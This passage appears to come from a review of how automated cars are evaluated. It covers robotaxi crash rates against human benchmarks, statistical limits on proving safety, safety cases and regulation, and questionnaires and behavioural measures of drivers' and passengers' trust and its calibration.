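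The researchers therefore tested it on a second route, where it steered around an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and got through a busy junction. On the training route, it stopped for a crossing pedestrian and avoided another while turning left.

These results show that a person can train a real car to do such things in an afternoon, but not how reliably the car does them, because the researchers do not report the number of test drives, takeovers, collisions or near misses on the campus. If the car drove the second route only once, its success does not rule out a high failure rate, since even a policy that fails 95% of the time would succeed on one drive in 20. The researchers also did not compare the method with another on the same roads or measure the operator's workload.

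### Disengagements and remote assistance

Companies that test automated cars with a person at the wheel often count disengagements, the times when the person or the system switches the automation off. California required companies testing on its roads to report these counts, and journalists used them to rank the companies.

A disengagement rate has the same weaknesses as a takeover rate. A company with 50 disengagements in 100,000 miles in a city centre may have better cars than one with 5 in 100,000 miles on quiet suburban roads. A company can also improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before they take over, which makes testing more dangerous. Replaying each disengagement in a simulator can show whether a crash would have followed, but only if the simulated road users react realistically.

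Cars without a driver have no such disengagements to count, but people may still help them. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, can contact a human agent for information in difficult or unusual situations. Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. Remote assistance differs from remote operation, in which a person controls the vehicle directly, but US federal crash records do not distinguish between them.

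A robotaxi's crash rate therefore measures the car together with its support staff, which is the right measure for a passenger or a pedestrian. To estimate what the policy can do alone, evaluators would also need to know how often it requests help and what happens when that help is late or wrong.

### Crashes per million miles

The usual measure of a deployed car's safety is its crash rate per million miles, compared with that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo's latest figures (2026), released on 24 September, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

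| Type of outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row compares about three Waymo crashes with the roughly 58 that the human benchmark predicts. The exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 99% fewer crashes. For crashes with any injury, the interval is about 79% to 85% fewer. These calculations treat the human benchmark as exact.

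The benefit varies with the type of crash. This table covers crashes with any reported injury, and the intervals come from the same calculation:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% | −98% to −94% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% | −58% to −36% |
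| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% | −100% to −90% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | −97% to −84% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | −94% to −74% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% | −92% to −63% |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions. Other drivers cause many of these, and an automated car has limited ways to avoid being hit.

A fair comparison between robotaxis and human drivers depends on matching the human benchmark to where the robotaxis drive. Waymo's benchmark uses police records and mileage from the same areas, excludes motorways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would therefore show a 66% reduction in injury crashes instead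 of 90%.

The benchmark and the robotaxi rate also have to count the same thing. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. In the United States in 2022, human drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make its cars look much worse than they are.

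Finally, people do not report every crash, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, the benchmark for injury crashes would be about 2.56, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

### An independent check

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to avoid estimating unreported crashes. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. They read descriptions of 736 automated-car crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of them.

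Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). This agrees with Waymo's own conclusion, and the agreement is valuable because the two analyses use different methods, though both rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

Breaking the 64 crashes down by type leaves much more uncertainty. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did (interval 63% to 98%). Other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often, but the interval includes the possibility of no difference. Three crashes involved cyclists, which is 19% more than expected at the human rate (interval 62% fewer to 269% more). Waymo's later data on injuries to cyclists are much more informative because they cover over five times the distance.

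### Objections to the robotaxi figures

Robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo car. This probably explains some of the reduction in injuries, but Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which airbags deployed fell by a similar percentage.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than recent human-driven cars, and 92% fewer than all cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference. This is a good answer to critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), who argue that comparing new, sensor-laden cars with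 the average car may mostly show the benefit of automatic braking. But human crash rates also include crashes by drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating the average does not make a car "safe".

The figures exclude motorways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Infobae that overall figures can serve as public relations and understate unusual cases and minor incidents.

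Waymo averages its crash rate over several generations of software. This gives more data, but a dangerous new version could have little effect on the average until it had driven many miles.

The figures also don't apply to automated cars in general. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, and passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills. Among robotaxi companies, only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for a comparison. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal reports on driverless crashes, but it lacks mileage data, so it can compare only the mix of crash types, not how often crashes happen.

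Operators also seldom disclose how much they used reinforcement learning with human supervisors to train their systems. Waymo's record is evidence that automated cars can be much safer than average drivers on certain roads, but not evidence for HACO, H-DSAC or any similar method.

### How many miles would prove that a car prevents deaths?

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a large fleet provides little evidence about them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the scale of the problem in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that an automated car's rate is lower takes this distance without a death:

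3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles, and if two died, to about 578 million.

Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires far more miles. The 95% margin of error on a count of n deaths is about 1.96√n, which is 20% of n when n is about 96. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

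The benchmark also affects how many miles are needed. In the places and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers had about 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting vehicles rather than deaths. At that rate, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Waymo had none in the study's 50 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only 1.1 over that distance, and would have none about a third of the time.

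Waymo considers its 271 million miles too few for a separate comparison of fatal crashes, and it offers simulation as additional evidence. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's driving system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is a useful test of how the system handles known dangers, but it cannot reveal new kinds of crash that the system might cause.

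Outcomes that happen more often take fewer miles to test. The human benchmark is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would show an improvement over human drivers.

### Safety cases and what regulators require

Crash statistics are available only after a car is on the road. To justify putting it there, developers write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. In its safety case, Waymo explains the system, the methods and metrics used to test it, and the results.

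In a safety case for the Tianjin car, the developers might claim that it reliably stops for pedestrians on campus in daylight. They would divide this into smaller claims: the sensors detect the pedestrian, the policy commands braking, and the brakes stop the car in time. Each would need its own evidence, such as detection rates on recorded drives, tests of the frozen policy with dummies, and measured stopping distances. A simulator could supply many variations of the scene if the developers had checked it against the real car. Developers usually write the safety case themselves and may overlook a danger, so an independent assessor should look for missing claims as well as check the evidence.

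The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to document their safety argument, submit to audits and tests, and report on safety after approval. Manufacturers that rely on simulation must also show that the simulator is credible for that purpose. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles based on careful and competent human drivers, a stricter standard than the average driver.

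In the United States, the federal Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact, so switching it off just before a crash does not remove the crash from the record. Since June 2025, the order has excluded many trivial incidents, which makes the reports easier to compare with police records. The order does not require a safety case before deployment, and no national rule requires companies to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month and location, so that independent researchers can calculate crash rates for every operator.

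## How is a user's trust in an automated car measured?

A low crash rate is a good reason to trust an automated car, but it does not show whether people trust it. Researchers try to measure trust from people's answers to questions, their behavior, and bodily reactions such as sweating. All three can change for reasons unrelated to trust, so the first step is to define it.

### What is trust?

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, here the car, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs lead to trust, trust to an intention, and the intention to behaviour. For example, a passenger who has seen a car stop for ten pedestrians believes that it detects them well, so she trusts it to stop for the next one. She decides to go on reading, and her resulting behaviour,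 letting the car drive while she reads, is called reliance.

Lee and See note that reliance also depends on workload, people's confidence in their own ability, and whether they have time to switch the automation on. Overworked drivers may rely on a car they doubt, and confident drivers may drive manually even though they trust the car.

Several other concepts are easy to confuse with trust:

| Concept | Meaning | How it can differ from trust |
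|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Letting the car drive | A tired driver may rely on a car she does not trust |
| Acceptance | Being willing to buy or use the car | Someone may trust a robotaxi but find it too expensive |
| Comfort | Finding the ride pleasant | A car that people trust may still make them carsick |
| Perceived safety | Feeling out of danger at the moment | A passenger may feel safe on an empty road in a car he would not trust in a city |

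The right measure also depends on the person's role. A robotaxi passenger cannot take over, so researchers have no takeovers to count, and the passenger relies on the car mainly by getting in. A driver who must be ready to take over relies on the car too much if they stop watching the road. A pedestrian relies on the car by stepping out in front of it, but has not chosen to use it and has often seen it for only a few seconds. Researchers can measure how close the car is when a pedestrian decides to cross, since it makes little sense to ask pedestrians whether the system is dependable.

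### Disposition, experience and situation

Some people tend to trust machines even before they encounter a particular car. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) presents a short scale for measuring this tendency, based partly on an online study of 669 people. Measuring how readily someone trusts other people is a poor substitute for such a scale. Across four studies in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), trust in a system usually rose with people's general tendency to trust machines, but it mostly had no significant relationship with their tendency to trust humans.

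Trust also changes with experience. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, found that takeovers and malfunctions reduced trust, which recovered as the car kept driving without errors. Walker, Forster and colleagues, in *Trust in automated vehicles*, also conclude that experience is vital to how people adjust their trust. A rating collected a minute after a malfunction can therefore differ from one collected an hour later, even if the car has not changed.

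Trust also depends on the situation. The same person may trust a car on a motorway but not at a junction full of cyclists. Existing measures were too general to capture this, so Holthausen developed a separate questionnaire in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*.

To tell these three kinds of trust apart, an evaluator should measure disposition to trust before the first drive, trust in the car after each drive, and situational trust right after each event. Otherwise, one car may seem more trustworthy than another only because more technology enthusiasts happened to be in the group that tested it.

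### The 12-item Trust in Automation Scale

The most widely used questionnaire comes from work for the US Air Force. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) asked seven students of linguistics or English which words in a long list had to do with trust. Another 120 people then rated how closely 96 words related to trust or distrust. In a third experiment, participants judged how similar pairs of words were. The researchers grouped the words into 12 clusters and wrote a statement for each.

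People rate the 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are positive, for instance that the system is dependable or that the person feels confident in it. The other five are negative, for instance that the system misleads people or that its actions will cause harm. To calculate a score, the researcher subtracts the rating of each negative statement from 8 and then averages all 12 numbers. If a passenger gives every positive statement a 5 and every negative one a 2, the score is (7 × 5 + 5 × 6)/12, or about 5.4. Without the subtraction, it would be 3.75.

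**The scale was not properly tested at first.** The original paper reported no test of reliability or validity. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review of the scale, points out that Jian's participants judged single words, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements. One item measures familiarity with the system rather than trust. Changing that answer from 1 to 7 raises the total score by half a point, even if the person became familiar with the system by watching it fail.

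Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, because the words that people linked most strongly to trust were the ones they linked least to distrust. The correlation between the two sets of average ratings was about −0.95. But this correlation is across words and does not show how one person feels about one car, and someone can be confident in a car while still being wary of it.

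Later studies used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports two related factors, one for the negative statements and one for the positive. In an online experiment with 1,485 people, Scharowski and Perrig likewise found that a questionnaire meant to measure a single factor separated into trust and distrust. The wording could explain the split, since people may respond differently to negative statements whatever the topic. Until that is settled, it is sensible to report the positive and negative averages as well as the total. Someone who answers 6 to everything has strong mixed feelings, while someone who answers 4 to everything may have no opinion, yet their total scores are close, at 4.3 and 4.0.

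**Is it reliable?** The usual test is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items. In its standardised form it is

α = k·r̄ / [1 + (k − 1)·r̄]

where k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between them, after reversing the negative ones. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, alpha was 0.94 to 0.95. With 12 items, an alpha of 0.94 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.57. Two items with the same correlation would have an alpha of only 0.72, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its items are only moderately related. A high alpha is also compatible with two factors, and it does not show that the items measure trust.

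**Do trust scores change with a car's quality?** In the first two studies in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, 540 people in the United States each read a description of an AI system, which for about a third of them was a self-driving car. Average scores differed by 1.6 standard deviations, a very large effect, between people who read about a car that performed well and those who read about one that performed badly. The difference was about the same when the descriptions varied the car's integrity instead of its performance. Because participants only read about the car, the result does not show how well the scale detects smaller differences between cars that people have ridden in.

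The same work produced a three-item version for repeated use. The items state that the person is confident in the system, finds it reliable and can trust it. This version had an alpha of 0.97 and distinguished good systems from bad ones. The researchers tested it on a virtual assistant, so it still needs to be tested with cars.

*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original survey, which at least 100 reports had used unaltered, skews answers towards positive ratings. An average of 5 out of 7 is therefore weak evidence that people trust a car. Comparing two cars' scores is safer, because the bias should largely cancel if it raises both by a similar amount.

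### Körber's questionnaire and the situational scale

Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2019) has 19 statements, which people rate from 1 to 5. They cover six topics:

- Competence and reliability: the system judges situations correctly.
- Predictability: the person could understand why things happened.
- Familiarity: the person has used similar systems before.
- The developers' intentions: they care about the user's well-being.
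- General disposition: automated systems usually work well.
- Trust itself: the person trusts the system and can rely on it.

The evaluator reverses the ratings of negative statements by subtracting them from 6, then averages the ratings for each topic separately. A single total would mix the reasons for trust with trust itself. For example, a new display might raise the predictability score from 2 to 4 while the trust score stays at 3. The separate scores would show that people understand the car better but do not trust it more.

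HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) gives Körber's questionnaire 62% on its checklist for scale development, compared with 46% for the 12-item scale. Körber reported tests of reliability and validity, but he added two of the items after the analysis and did not test the factor structure separately.

Holthausen's scale measures trust in a single situation. People judge, for example, how risky the situation was and whether the car reacted appropriately. This makes the scale suitable for use after a near miss or a difficult junction, because an average over a whole drive could hide the one junction where the passenger stopped trusting the car.

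### Behaviour and bodily signals

Stopping people to fill in a questionnaire interrupts the drive and may change how they feel about it. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, list several signals that researchers have used to follow trust continuously, including gaze, gestures such as crossed arms, brain activity and skin conductance. These and other common signals all have alternative explanations:

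| Signal | Usual interpretation | Another reason it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | Fewer takeovers mean more trust | The driver takes over to use a different exit |
| Gaze | Looking at the road less means more trust | The driver is falling asleep |
| Time on another task | More time on it means more trust | An urgent message has arrived |
| Skin conductance | A rise means less trust | The car is getting hot |
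| Heart rate | A rise means less trust | The passenger has just drunk coffee |

Skin conductance rises when people sweat, because sweat conducts electricity. Skin conductance and heart rate mainly indicate arousal, which can be pleasant or unpleasant, so a passenger who enjoys fast bends may produce the same readings as one who fears them.

Researchers can rule out some other explanations by comparing the same person on the same road at the same temperature, with and without automation. They can also ask drivers after each takeover why they did it, since a driver who wanted a different exit should not count as distrustful. For bodily signals, they can record a resting baseline and leave out moments when the car brakes hard, because the jolt itself can cause a reaction.

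### Do the different measures agree?

People who report more trust in a system also tend to report a stronger intention to use it. For each system in the first two studies in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, a model that included the trust score, people's backgrounds and the quality of the system explained more than 70% of the variation in intention to use it. In the first study, the trust score was the only significant predictor in that model. But people answered the questions about trust and intention in the same sitting, so part of the relationship may reflect a tendency among some people to give high ratings to everything.

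Whether trust ratings agree with behaviour is harder to establish, because behaviour also has other causes. Sheng and colleagues cite a 2018 driving study by Körber and others in which people with lower trust took over from the car more often. This could be because a person takes over less as their trust grows, or only because cautious people give lower ratings and take over more often than relaxed people.

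Here is an invented example with two drives per person:

| Person | Trust rating, first and second drive | Takeovers, first and second drive |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, then 3 | 8, then 8 |
| Ben | 4, then 5 | 5, then 5 |
| Chloe | 6, then 7 | 2, then 2 |

Across the three people, higher trust goes with fewer takeovers. But each person's trust rose between drives while their number of takeovers stayed the same, so in this example counting takeovers would not reveal changes in trust. To test whether ratings, behaviour and bodily signals agree, researchers need to record all of them during the same events, several times per person, and calculate the correlations within each person.

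### Nine incidents, one hundred people

Sheng and colleagues recorded ratings and takeover choices repeatedly. They recruited 100 people online and first asked how much they trusted automated vehicles. Each person then went through nine simulated incidents in random order. There were three each of a pedestrian crossing the road, a stopped truck blocking the lane, and a truck approaching in the next lane. For each incident:

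1. The person watched a video of the car approaching, filmed from the driver's seat.
2. They chose whether to take over.
3. They watched the car handle the incident, either automatically or under manual control, depending on their choice.
4. They rated the car's predictability, whether they could count on it, their faith in how it would handle similar incidents, and their overall trust, each from 1 to 7. The average was their new trust score.

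The researchers treated each score as an imperfect reading of the person's real trust, and modelled the change over an incident as

trust after = α · trust before + β + random variation

They estimated α and β separately for each combination of incident and choice. With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 1.2, a trust score of 4 would rise to 4.4 on average, and a score of 7 would fall to 6.8.

Trust tended to rise when people let the car drive, and to stay the same or fall when they took over. This does not show that taking over reduces trust. People who took over did not see the car handle the incident, which might have reassured them. They may also have been less trusting to begin with. Showing the automatic drive to a random subset of the people who took over would help to separate these explanations.

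#### Did trust predict the takeovers?

Sheng and colleagues compared two models of the takeover choice. In both, the probability of letting the car drive is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), with x = b · (reward for success) + (1 − b) · (reward for failure)

Here b is the person's belief that the car will cope. In one model, b is fixed for each type of incident, and in the other it depends on trust. For incidents involving a pedestrian, the researchers set the rewards at 3 for success and −9 for failure. If b is 0.9, x is 1.8 and the probability that the person takes over is 14%. If b falls to 0.6, x is −1.8 and the probability rises to 86%.

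The model that included trust fitted people's choices better than the model without it, with a log-likelihood of −359 compared with −447. Over 900 choices, these figures correspond to a typical probability of 67% for the option people chose, compared with 61% without trust. People were most likely to take over for a pedestrian, less likely for an obstacle, and least likely for the approaching truck.

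That is good evidence that ratings and choices are related, but much of the improvement in predictions could come from stable differences between people, as in the invented example. The model without trust treats everyone alike, so it can't account for a person who always takes over. A stronger comparison would give each person their own fixed tendency to take over and test whether changes in trust still improve the predictions.

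The formula also predicts takeovers poorly for the approaching truck. The researchers set the rewards for that incident at 1 and 0, so the predicted chance of a takeover can never fall below 27%, however much the person trusts the car. In a later simulator experiment, none of the 22 participants took over for the truck. If the true chance had been 27%, that result would occur in about one in a thousand experiments.

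#### What videos cannot show

A person watching a video cannot be hurt, does not feel the car brake, and may have more time to decide than a real driver. The videos also included no crashes or near-crashes, for ethical reasons, so the study shows how trust changes as a car succeeds but not how far trust falls after a failure.

The simulator experiment came closer to real driving. Participants sat on a moving platform and recorded their trust by pressing buttons on the steering wheel. Eleven people faced the approaching truck first, then the obstacle, then the pedestrian, while the other eleven faced them in the opposite order. The first group took over less, and their trust was generally higher.

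In the first group, average trust rose at the start and then fell at the obstacle and the pedestrian. In the second, it dropped sharply at the pedestrian and slowly recovered. The order of the same events can therefore affect trust, so an evaluator who compares two cars should vary the order or keep it the same for both. A single rating at the end of the drive would have missed most of these changes in trust.

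### A safety filter in simulated motor racing

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) measured each participant's crashes, sense of control, satisfaction and trust. The 83 participants drove a racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, while a program called a safety filter corrected commands that could lead to a crash or take the car off the track.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to estimate V, the safety margin in the car's present state, and Q, the margin that would remain after a particular action. A conventional "last-resort" filter does nothing until V reaches zero and then takes over completely. The new filter acts earlier and more gently. It chooses the action closest to the driver's own that satisfies

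Q(state, action) ≥ 0.7 · V(state)

If the margin is 10, the action must leave at least 7. A driver who brakes slightly too late therefore gets a little extra braking instead of a sudden emergency stop.

Twenty-nine people used the new filter, 29 used the last-resort filter and 25 had no filter. Everyone was told they might receive help from an AI assistant. They drove for five minutes without help, ten in their assigned condition, and another five without help. For each topic, they rated one positive and one negative statement from 1 to 5. The statements about trust were that they trusted the assistant to keep them safe and that they worried it would cause an accident.

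These are the results for the ten-minute session:

| Measure | New filter compared with no filter | New filter compared with last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per minute | Significantly fewer | No significant difference |
| Felt control | No significant difference | Significantly higher |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |
| Trustworthiness | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

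The new filter and the last-resort filter had similar safety records, but people felt more in control with the new one and were more satisfied with it. An evaluation based only on crashes would not have shown this difference. Counting interventions would have been misleading, because the new filter changed the driver's commands 30% of the time and the last-resort filter only 20%. The new filter's changes were smaller on average (0.18 compared with 0.31, on a scale that combines steering, throttle and brake), which probably explains why people felt more in control.

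The only significant difference in trust was between people who had a working filter and those who had none. The group without a filter reported less trust, but they were rating an assistant that did not exist. The experiment did not show that people trusted the new filter more than the conventional one. With 29 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, so a smaller difference in trust may exist.

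The short questionnaires add some uncertainty. Alpha was 0.68 for trust, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52 between the two statements. For predictability it was only 0.18, a correlation of about 0.1, so those two statements hardly measured the same thing. Little weight should therefore be given to the finding that people rated the last-resort filter as significantly less predictable than no filter.

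Each person tried only one condition, and the comparisons are between group averages, so they do not show whether the people who crashed less also trusted the filter more. The participants were driving, so their trust in an assistant may differ from a passenger's trust in a self-driving car.

### Do studies of human-supervised driving measure passengers' trust?

The best-known studies of human-in-the-loop safe reinforcement learning for driving mostly do not measure users' trust. The main results for HACO, HAIM-DRL, PE-RLHF, RAIL and H-DSAC include no passenger ratings of trust, although the PE-RLHF paper's title begins with the word "trustworthy". In the PVP study, only the supervisors gave ratings, and none of the questions was about trust. These papers are only a small selection from the field.

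Studies that ask users about a car's driving may not ask about trust. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) tested a simulated car that asks its user to choose between two actions, such as slowing down and overtaking. Twenty-two people tried three versions and rated five statements about each from 1 to 7. They gave the new version an average of 5.4 for driving the way they wanted, compared with 4.7 and 4.3 for the others. None of the statements mentioned trust, and a user may like a car's speed and choice of lane without trusting it to avoid a crash.

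Researchers could measure trust with little extra work by freezing the policy after training and letting people who had not supervised it ride as passengers in the simulator. They could answer the three-item scale after each drive, including drives in which the policy makes a mistake. The ratings would show whether passengers trust a policy more when it commits fewer violations, which researchers cannot learn from the supervisors' opinions.

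## Do people trust automated cars as much as they should?

Trusting a car more makes accidents more likely if it often fails to detect cyclists, so a car that scores 6 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire is not necessarily better than one that scores 4. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it, which is dangerous unless the car can drive safely without monitoring.

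Lee and See give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

### Calibration and resolution

Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the car can do. It has good resolution if it changes when the car's ability changes. Suppose a car handles 98% of motorway stretches without help but only 60% of roadworks, and two drivers estimate these figures:

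| | Motorway | Roadworks | Average | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's real success rate | 98% | 60% | 79% | |
| Dana's estimate | 95% | 63% | 79% | 3 points |
| Eli's estimate | 79% | 79% | 79% | 19 points |

Both drivers' average trust equals the car's average ability, so a single question about trust in the car would not reveal any difference between them. But Eli trusts the car too much at roadworks and too little on the motorway. If both take over whenever they expect a success rate below 70%, Dana takes over at roadworks and Eli never does, so his car mishandles 40% of roadworks. If the threshold is 90%, Eli takes over everywhere.

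A driver can also have good resolution and still trust the car too little. A third driver who estimated 68% and 30% would get the 38-point difference between the two kinds of road right but would underrate the car by 30 points on both.

This example uses estimated success rates because they can be compared directly with the car's record, whereas a trust rating of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular success rate. Researchers can use ratings to check whether trust rises and falls with the car's ability. To find out whether people trust a car too much, they need predictions like Dana's or observations of what people do when the car is about to fail.

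### Trust after a failure

To test whether trust is calibrated, an experimenter varies how well the car drives and checks whether trust and takeovers change with it. Asking people whether they trust a system the right amount is a poor substitute, because someone who trusts it too much will probably say yes. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* relied on such self-assessments because it had no measure of the system's performance, which it acknowledges a direct test requires.

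Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself on a motorway. The drivers could watch YouTube but remained responsible for safety. The first drive was sunny and the car drove reliably. On the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the drivers believed that half their payment depended on how well the drive went.

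| Measure | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 | 1.8 |
| Takeovers | 1.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% | 0.7 |

All three measures changed in the right direction, and the effects were large. But the experiment cannot show whether trust fell by the right amount, because the researchers did not establish how much more likely the car was to fail on the second drive. They also changed the weather, the steering and the payment together, so any of the three could explain the result. Every driver did the low-risk drive first, but Ebinger and colleagues argue that this should have made the fall in trust smaller, because trust usually grows with use.

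On a third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, early in the drive for half the drivers and late for the other half. Trust fell by an average of 31% in the early group and 35% in the late group, which was not a significant difference. In the early group, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it eventually recovered fully. Drivers watched the road more after the first swerve, but soon watched it as little as before.

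Ebinger and colleagues see these quick adjustments as a sign of good calibration. Full recovery of trust would be right if someone had fixed the fault that made the car swerve, but these drivers had seen two dangerous failures in about 15 minutes and had little reason to rule out a third. Their trust may therefore have recovered too quickly. A third swerve near the end of the drive would have shown whether they were ready for it.

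### How drivers react when the car fails without warning

*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested drivers' readiness more directly. Forty-five people each made five 25-minute drives through a simulated city, in a car that steered and braked but required them to keep watching. The car drove faultlessly for 22 of them, but for the other 23 it reached its limits five times per drive and gave them four seconds' warning to take over.

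Near the end of the last drive, the car failed in the same way for everyone. It did not slow down for a 10 km/h speed limit sign, and it gave no warning as it continued towards a construction barrier 50 metres beyond the sign.

| | Faultless car | Car with announced limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Average trust over all drives (1 to 5) | 3.54 | 3.21 |
| Took over only after passing the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
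| Less than 1.5 seconds from a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

The drivers who had experienced the car's limits trusted it less and reacted faster. If one driver were picked at random from each group, the one who had experienced the limits would react faster about 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 51% to 84%). The difference in collisions is far too small to support a conclusion.

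Lower trust may not have caused the faster reactions. The researchers recruited the groups several months apart, and the second group trusted the car about 0.7 standard deviations less before its first drive. Its members had also practised taking over more than 20 times by the time of the failure, which could have made them faster regardless of how much they trusted the car.

The drivers of the faultless car had seen it drive for about two hours without a mistake. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as one every 40 minutes, so it is weak evidence that looking away is safe, even though it may feel convincing.

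### Do explanations improve calibration or just raise trust?

Many designers hope that a car will earn the right amount of trust by explaining what it is doing. Testing this requires a good car and a bad car, each with and without explanations. Here are some invented trust ratings from 1 to 7:

| | Good car | Bad car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Explanation A | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
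| Explanation B | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Explanation A raises trust in the good car and the bad car equally, so it encourages people to rely on the bad one. Explanation B helps people tell the cars apart, although it slightly lowers average trust. In a study that used only the good car, A would wrongly appear better.

Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, varied reliability and transparency in a simulator study with 30 people. As the title indicates, both were associated with more trust, as measured by behaviour. Well-calibrated trust should rise with a car's reliability, but a rise that comes from transparency is an improvement only if the car deserves the extra trust.

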